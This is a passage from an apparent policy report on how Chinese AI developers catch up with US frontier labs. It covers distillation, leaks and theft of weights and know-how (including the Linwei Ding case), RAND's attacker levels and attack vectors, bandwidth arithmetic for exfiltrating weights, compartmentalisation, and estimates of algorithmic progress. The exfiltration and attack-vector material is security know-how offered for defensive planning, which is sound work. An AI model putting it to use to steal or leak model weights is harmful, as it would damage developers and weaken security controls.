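Those delays are weaker evidence because the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad at about the same time. The insiders blamed both measures, and one said that the rental restrictions had hit Moonshot especially hard because it relied on servers in Southeast Asia. CafeF, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek's researchers tried to isolate the effect of distillation and estimated that China's lag would grow from between three and six months to about nine months if every distillation channel closed. The forecast is reported third-hand, but it suggests that people at one of the accused companies think distillation shortens the lag by several months.

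## Theft of weights and code: recorded cases and expert assessments

Anthropic could count the exchanges in distillation campaigns because they passed through its own servers, but a theft may leave no similar record. The public evidence consists of two leaked models, one criminal conviction, a few breaches and some lawsuits, so assessments of theft beyond these cases depend largely on the judgement of security experts.

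### What a thief can do with stolen weights

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief would also need only computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also easier to steal than the weights, because many employees need to know it and one engineer can memorise it.

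To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so nine could hold R1 with little room to spare, and a working system would need a few more. A research institute could find that many chips even under strict export controls.

Serving a stolen model to many people is much harder than running it for a few. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thousand researchers each using 100,000 tokens a day would cost up to $500 a day, while a hundred million customers each using 10,000 tokens a day would cost up to $5 million. A stolen model would therefore be more useful to a lagging country short of chips inside a laboratory or an intelligence agency than as a mass-market product.

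The thief could remove the model's safeguards, as with an open-weight model, and read the reasoning traces that its owner hides from customers. The stolen model would also be an unusually good teacher, since its weights provide the full probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. The owner could not close the thief's account or alter the answers. The thief could probably avoid watermarks too, since developers usually add them as the model chooses its tokens, a step the thief would control. The thief could also distil the model into smaller ones that run on fewer chips, which would partly make up for the chip shortage that limits use of the original.

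The weights would not include the training data, the code or the lessons from failed experiments, so the follower would still have to work out how to build the next model before the stolen one became outdated.

### Leaks and breaches on record

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites press reports about Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2023 Meta offered Llama's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

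Neither leak required a break-in, because the weights had already gone to people outside the company. The leaks also did little to help China in particular, since anyone could download the files. Meta released Llama's successor openly in July 2023, so the first leak gave Chinese developers a head start of a few months at most.

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole know-how by copying details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. The leak of Anthropic's Claude Code source code, mentioned earlier, also exposed something valuable but not the model weights.

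AI companies have also accused one another of theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, which denied the allegations. Even if xAI is right, the secrets moved from one US company to another, which would not have helped China catch up.

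No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, and the cases that have become public since then concern other kinds of secrets.

This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Large technology companies with strong security have lost secrets before. In Operation Aurora, intruders used targeted phishing to compromise trade secrets at Google and other US companies. In 2022, Microsoft confirmed that a hacking group had stolen some of its source code.

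Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a US company could compare them with its own and easily recognise a direct copy. The published models are therefore unlikely to be stolen copies. Theft would be much less likely to be discovered if a state kept the stolen model for its intelligence agencies, or let a developer privately train its own models on the stolen model's outputs.

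### The case of Linwei Ding

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets with a link to China, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took confidential files but no model weights. Ding, hired in 2019, uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023 and downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he left the company. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages.

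According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips might value these files more than a single model, because they could help its engineers get more out of the chips they have or design better ones. But the files would take longer to become useful, since the engineers would first have to build and test the hardware and software.

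While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan described Ding's experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern allegedly used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

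In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

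On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

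On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus, three of its affiliates and Zhisuan. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

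Google's safeguards did not stop one engineer, Ding, from removing large amounts of confidential material over about a year, but it is much less clear that China gained anything. Prosecutors argued that the material could have given Ding's companies an unfair advantage, which does not show that it did. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but accounts of the case do not connect it with any leading Chinese model. Ding's intentions, though relevant to his guilt, do not affect whether China gained, since the files would be just as useful to a private start-up as to a government laboratory.

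### How RAND rated the attackers

RAND had few cases to study, so it asked experts what different attackers could do. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. The list includes software flaws, stolen passwords, tampering with suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. It also includes distillation, because that can imitate a model without copying the file that holds its weights.

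An attack vector was listed if there was evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, if several experts said attackers had used it in secret, or if most experts who commented on it agreed that it was new but likely. Each of the five security levels matches one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
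| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, encryption, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, regular outside reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, monitoring for insider threats |
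| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into the hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, security equal to that for top-secret material |

The experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. An operation succeeds even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, for example by obtaining a useful password. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND showed them draft scores, revised the scores after their comments and held workshops where they could debate the results.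 It describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

Eight attack vectors were scored as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. A company that has planned only for criminals may therefore have no defence against these eight vectors. The scores help security teams decide what to protect against next.

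The scores are less useful for estimating the chance that somebody will steal a frontier model. A developer with better security than the imagined victim would be harder to attack than the scores suggest. But an attacker can try more than once, and ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The experts may also underestimate methods that nobody has yet detected.

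The experts agreed most about weaker attackers and ordinary digital break-ins, for which there are many known incidents. They agreed much less about states. Some thought level 3 security would stop everyone, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The ratings are therefore least reliable on whether a determined intelligence agency could get the weights, which is the question that matters most for catch-up between countries.

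### Limits on how fast weights can leave

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is so large. At level 4, special hardware would limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold it. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file in bits / upload speed in bits per second

Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and three months at one megabit a second. A strict limit on transfer speed would therefore give the security team much longer to notice the theft and cut the connection. The thief could shorten the transfer by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which would reduce the 22 hours to between five and six, though the model would lose some quality.

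RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some thought they would be extremely effective and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt it. Much may depend on what the machines are used for. A data centre that sends customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second. A thief who took over the whole connection could remove a terabyte in about three days, but one who had to stay hidden in 1% of the traffic would need more than nine months. Machines used only for internal work could have a far stricter limit, but it would get in the way of researchers, who sometimes need to move whole models between data centres.

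An upload limit could not protect know-how this way. Two pages of text describing a new training method take about six kilobytes, which even the one-megabit connection would send in a twentieth of a second.

### Keeping know-how inside a company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to know-how in 2026 and identified 44 vectors. Most of the six new ones involve people, such as former employees, strangers who draw researchers into revealing conversations, and spies who watch or listen to researchers at work.

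A panel of 20 experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Some other routes of attack, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, also scored highly for every class. These attacks depend more on mistakes by the company and its staff than on the attacker's skill.

The panel's make-up may have influenced this result. Three members specialised in human-intelligence attacks, but only one was included as an AI research expert, so the panel had little expertise on which methods a rival could put to use. The experts also gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most of the panel thought an attack feasible, not that any particular attempt would probably succeed.

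The main recommended defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know more than a small part of them. At level 2, a company informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption, so even a spy planted by a foreign state could reach only one area. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Under such rules, an engineer in Ding's position might have been able to take Google's chip designs or its supercomputer software, but probably not both.

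AI tools can undermine this arrangement, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might suggest a secret technique to an employee who is not allowed to see it. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that do not run locally.

### The cost of secrecy to research

The higher levels would affect researchers' lives as well as their work. Level 4 sets strict rules for international travel, requires reviews of publications and social media, and allows remote work only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and might require the company to provide housing on site. Researchers would also find it harder to combine ideas from different fields, because their colleagues' work could be in a compartment they can't access.

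The panel's experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for defending against states. On the measures that would slow research, hardly anyone disputed the need for strong security or its high cost, but the experts disagreed on whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it. Experts in the 2024 study also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

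An example shows how much secrecy could set back the leader. Suppose that the leader's methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and that secrecy cuts this by a fifth, to about 2.4 times. If the follower kept up its old pace, a tenfold gap in effective compute would shrink to eightfold within a year. Leaks that made the follower's methods 25% more efficient would narrow the gap by the same amount, so in this example secrecy would benefit the leader only if it prevented larger leaks than that. The calculation slightly overstates the harm from secrecy, because a slower leader also gives the follower less to copy. But it also leaves out what the leader's companies would lose if they could no longer learn from one another.

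Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. This would spare researchers many of the restrictions, but the company would have to accept that a capable intelligence agency could probably learn its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should keep secret and which they should publish.

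### Security that could stop a leading state

In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting.

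Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in enclaves within that network, which are small groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution is for the sites to exchange their updates once a day on physical drives.

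Thiergart and colleagues expect automated AI research inside AI companies to become the most valuable use of frontier models. A model that does this work does not have to answer customers, so a company could cut it off from the internet, which it could hardly do if it earned its money by selling access to the model. Isolation would also protect the model against distillation, since the draft treats the model's outputs as secrets too.

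Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without a government's powers, or whether encryption can protect connections between distant sites from a leading state. Today's chips also lack some of the necessary protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to help secure their memory, and commercial chips are not designed to resist attackers who can physically reach them. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections.

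Developers have promised more modest protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its more capable models. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, which corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. It covered state-sponsored attackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, so it did not commit Anthropic to stopping a Chinese intelligence agency that developed a new attack specifically for the company. The paper also criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to security. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

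## How fast algorithmic know-how spreads

Most methods reach a follower without theft. No one directly tracks how ideas pass from one developer to another, so researchers rely on indirect measures, mainly how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls and how long rivals take to reproduce a breakthrough.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure progress in methods by choosing a test score and tracking how much training compute models need to reach it. They can also compare the scores of models trained with equal compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses such comparisons to estimate that methods improve two- to fivefold a year.

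The halving time of about eight months given earlier, or about a threefold improvement a year, comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly a twofold to sixfold improvement a year. The 2024 study covered only pre-training and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

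Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress over a wider range of abilities. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

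C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that factor is about six.

The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 alone would give an estimate of fourfold progress a year, and Llama 3.1 alone would give twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why these estimates differ so much. The full range of their estimates is from no progress to fiftyfold.

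Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took 12 levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he drew a line through the models that set successive records between 2023 and 2025 for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line, and nearly sixtyfold on an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can affect the results. Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and two-hundredfold.

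One critic suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a lot of compute relative to their ability. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at sixteenfold while the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. Even so, the critic expected roughly a thirteenfold fall over the following year at one of the highest levels.

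| Estimate | Models | What it includes | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Pre-training only | About threefold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 179, on 38 tests | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | About sixfold | 15 months |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Distilled and reasoning models too | Sixteen- to sixtyfold | 7 to 10 months |

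The last column shows how long a follower would take to reach the leader's present level if it had a tenth of the leader's compute and could not add more. The time ranges from just over half a year to about two years, depending on the estimate.

Prices for running models support the lower estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for training is tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

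### Why a known level gets cheaper so quickly

Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the cost of reaching a capability level that some model has already reached. The first two estimates are closer to measuring progress at the frontier, where better methods help the leader build something new. Catch-up can be faster because developers can use an existing model to generate training data for later ones, and because they know from its release that the level is attainable.

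The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of Scher's levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Anthropic already had more efficient methods when Grok 3 came out, so the line through the two models shows a difference between developers as if it were progress made in that week.

Higher running costs can offset some of the saving in training compute. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on tests. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and the extra tokens made it more expensive to run. A follower short of chips could train such a model easily, but it might still be expensive to offer to customers.

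More importantly, these estimates do not separate know-how from distillation. Beren Millidge of Zyphra argues that most of the measured progress comes from better data, including text that other models wrote. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute would make this look like a roughly thirtyfold improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Scher kept distilled models in because followers can learn from existing models. His figure therefore already includes part of the benefit of distillation, and adding a separate gain for it would count that part twice.

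### Methods that pay off only at scale

Measured progress can also continue for years after the method behind it is widely known, because a method's advantage can grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this in experiments comparing the transformer with the older LSTM. They used such results to reconstruct a decade of progress, and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho's 2024 study. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this 3,360-fold improvement came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. For models trained with very little compute, all the innovations together gave less than a hundredfold improvement.

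Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022. Chinese developers therefore had free access to both, even if those with less compute gained less from them.

The measured rate of progress even depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because their advantage grows as developers train larger models. Compared with ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at twofold, so they show no progress. A fast measured rate therefore does not prove that developers keep inventing methods or that rivals keep copying them.

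*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula, which multiplies compute by the efficiency of methods, is wrong for this reason. It also considers an extreme alternative in which better methods raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a follower that had reached its compute limit would gain nothing from another stolen or borrowed method until it got more chips.

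Reality is probably less extreme. The reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and extrapolates from very small experiments. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Differences between developers

If know-how spread quickly and completely, developers would get similar results from similar amounts of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depended on training compute, release date and developer. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual models.

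The gain in compute efficiency that developers had in common was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. But developers still differed widely in efficiency. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Which developer built a model explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the researchers included.

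This is some evidence that companies keep useful methods to themselves, but "secret sauce" here also includes better datasets and access to a good teacher model. Microsoft, for example, trained its Phi models on text written by other models, so its apparent secret may partly be distillation. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. Even after allowing for company and release date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, a much larger gap than DeepSeek's 2.3-fold advantage.

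At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The best model in the last period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first, and this increase far outweighed the gains from shared or private methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that these methods matter most for building small, efficient models. Borrowed know-how may therefore help a follower offer a good, cheap model sooner than it helps them match the leader's best. But the compute figures are based only on model size and the amount of training text, so they exclude most of the compute developers have since used for reinforcement learning.

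### How long rivals took to reproduce two breakthroughs

An AI method can spread within months, even before its developer publishes the details. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Outsiders knew the outline of its design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the details of its training. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method, so the team could not have relied on DeepMind's paper.

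RoseTTAFold, the copy, predicted shapes less accurately than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80% against 90% by Epoch AI's reading of published charts. It used roughly half as much training compute, but Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design. An outline and the knowledge that the problem was solvable got a small team most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months, but the remaining details still mattered.

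OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, using perhaps a tenth of the training compute. The method behind these reasoning models was unusually valuable. On tests such as GPQA and MATH, early reasoning models did about as well as conventional ones trained with ten times as much compute, though they cost more to run. This tenfold gain matches the compute gap in the earlier example, where the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Adopting the method would not have closed that gap, since OpenAI had it too.

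Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method even faster, within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, DeepSeek may have grasped the idea quickly and spent most of the four months between o1 and R1 on experiments, training and release.

Both lags are measured from the date the leader announced its result. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was further behind in research than the gap between the release dates. Both cases are also famous successes. Few people would hear about a rival that tried for two years to reproduce a method and gave up, so the typical lag may be longer.

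### Papers, people and conversations

Published papers used to contain most of the important methods, but companies now account for a smaller share of papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers empirical papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, finds that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen notably. Industry papers now describe their data and code more fully, possibly because companies mainly publish what no longer gives them an edge. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, although other researchers engage with these papers more.

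These figures suggest that the leading developers publish less, but they cover the whole industry and don't report OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind separately. Industry's share of papers can also fall because universities submit more. And what companies leave out matters more than how many papers they publish, since one paper as important as the transformer paper would help a follower more than hundreds of minor ones.

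Engineers can also take unpublished methods to a new employer. The available evidence suggests that this benefits the United States more than China. According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who move to US institutions stay, and it guesses that higher salaries are part of the reason. But the number of people who move is a poor measure of how much know-how moves with them, because a single engineer who returned to China with a leading developer's training recipe could matter more than many who stayed.

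Methods also leak through conference talks and casual conversations. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered these major risks, but nobody records most of these exchanges. Where inventors work may provide weak evidence of how much know-how spreads this way. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that AI patents are more geographically concentrated than other patents in both countries. This could be because people learn much of the craft from colleagues nearby, although companies also cluster where they can find investors and staff.

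### What the leader learns from the follower

DeepSeek has published two methods that developers anywhere can use. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens. This saves memory, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more customers at once.

The second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This removes the need to train a separate model to estimate what score to expect.

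Both methods save the resources that Chinese developers lack most, but a US company with ten times as many chips could save just as large a share of its own. DeepSeek also released the weights of its models, so others could study the complete design. OpenAI published no comparable account of how it built o1. US developers may now learn more from Chinese papers and open models than Chinese developers learn from American ones.

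*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that US and Chinese scientists engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that Chinese developers have also adopted US open models extensively. In the United States, Chinese models are used less in work that is closer to a commercial product. Chinese research may still influence US companies, since a company can adopt a Chinese training method such as GRPO without using or mentioning a Chinese model.

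Economists have found that companies in other industries also gain from their rivals' research. According to one paper that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a very rough proxy for technical ability, but Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

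### Copying or independent invention

The yearly rates and replication lags can't show whether a follower copied a method or found it independently. The 7.5-fold shared improvement would look the same whether one company made all the discoveries and the rest copied them, or all of them reached similar conclusions from the same public research.

Release dates cannot settle how much OpenAI's preview of o1 influenced DeepSeek. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before the preview, and later used it to train R1. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's announcement that a much larger effort would pay off, or the announcement may only have encouraged it to continue. Dated research notes from inside the company could help settle this.

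How much DeepSeek gained from o1 depends on what it would have done without it. If DeepSeek would have built a reasoning model by mid-2025 anyway, o1 saved it about six months on that method. If it would never have tried reinforcement learning on that scale, o1 helped it far more, even though DeepSeek may not have seen any of OpenAI's code.

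## How large the gap is, and how much each channel explains

Published estimates of how far China was behind in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that the gap had shrunk to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 is the better model, but much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of tests and the way people convert scores into months.

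### The gap on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 tests into one number, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. It relies on the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP, gives three gaps between US and Chinese models based on Epoch AI's chart: about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison in the report puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

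Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142 | DeepSeek-R1, 139 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 17 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
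| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 | 4.3 |

The first and last rows use SCSP's figures and the others use Epoch AI's tables. Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro added about three months to the gap in a single day, although nothing had changed in China. If SCSP had taken its November reading a week earlier, it would have found a gap of about five points instead of nine.

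In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. This lag doesn't jump when the leader releases a new model. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. For example, US models passed Qwen3-Max's score in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the lag was seven months both just before and just after Gemini 3 Pro came out. By this measure, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

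Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the lag varying between four and 14 months. Converting points into months would give a much longer lag for 2023, because 26 points at 14 points a year is 22 months. The conversion works only when the gap is fairly small and the frontier is advancing steadily. Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, a spread equal to nearly a year of progress at the frontier, so the long-run average is more reliable than any single row of the table.

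The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI measured the lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, for each day from January to late May 2026. It recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this standard, but six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap on the index was eight points.

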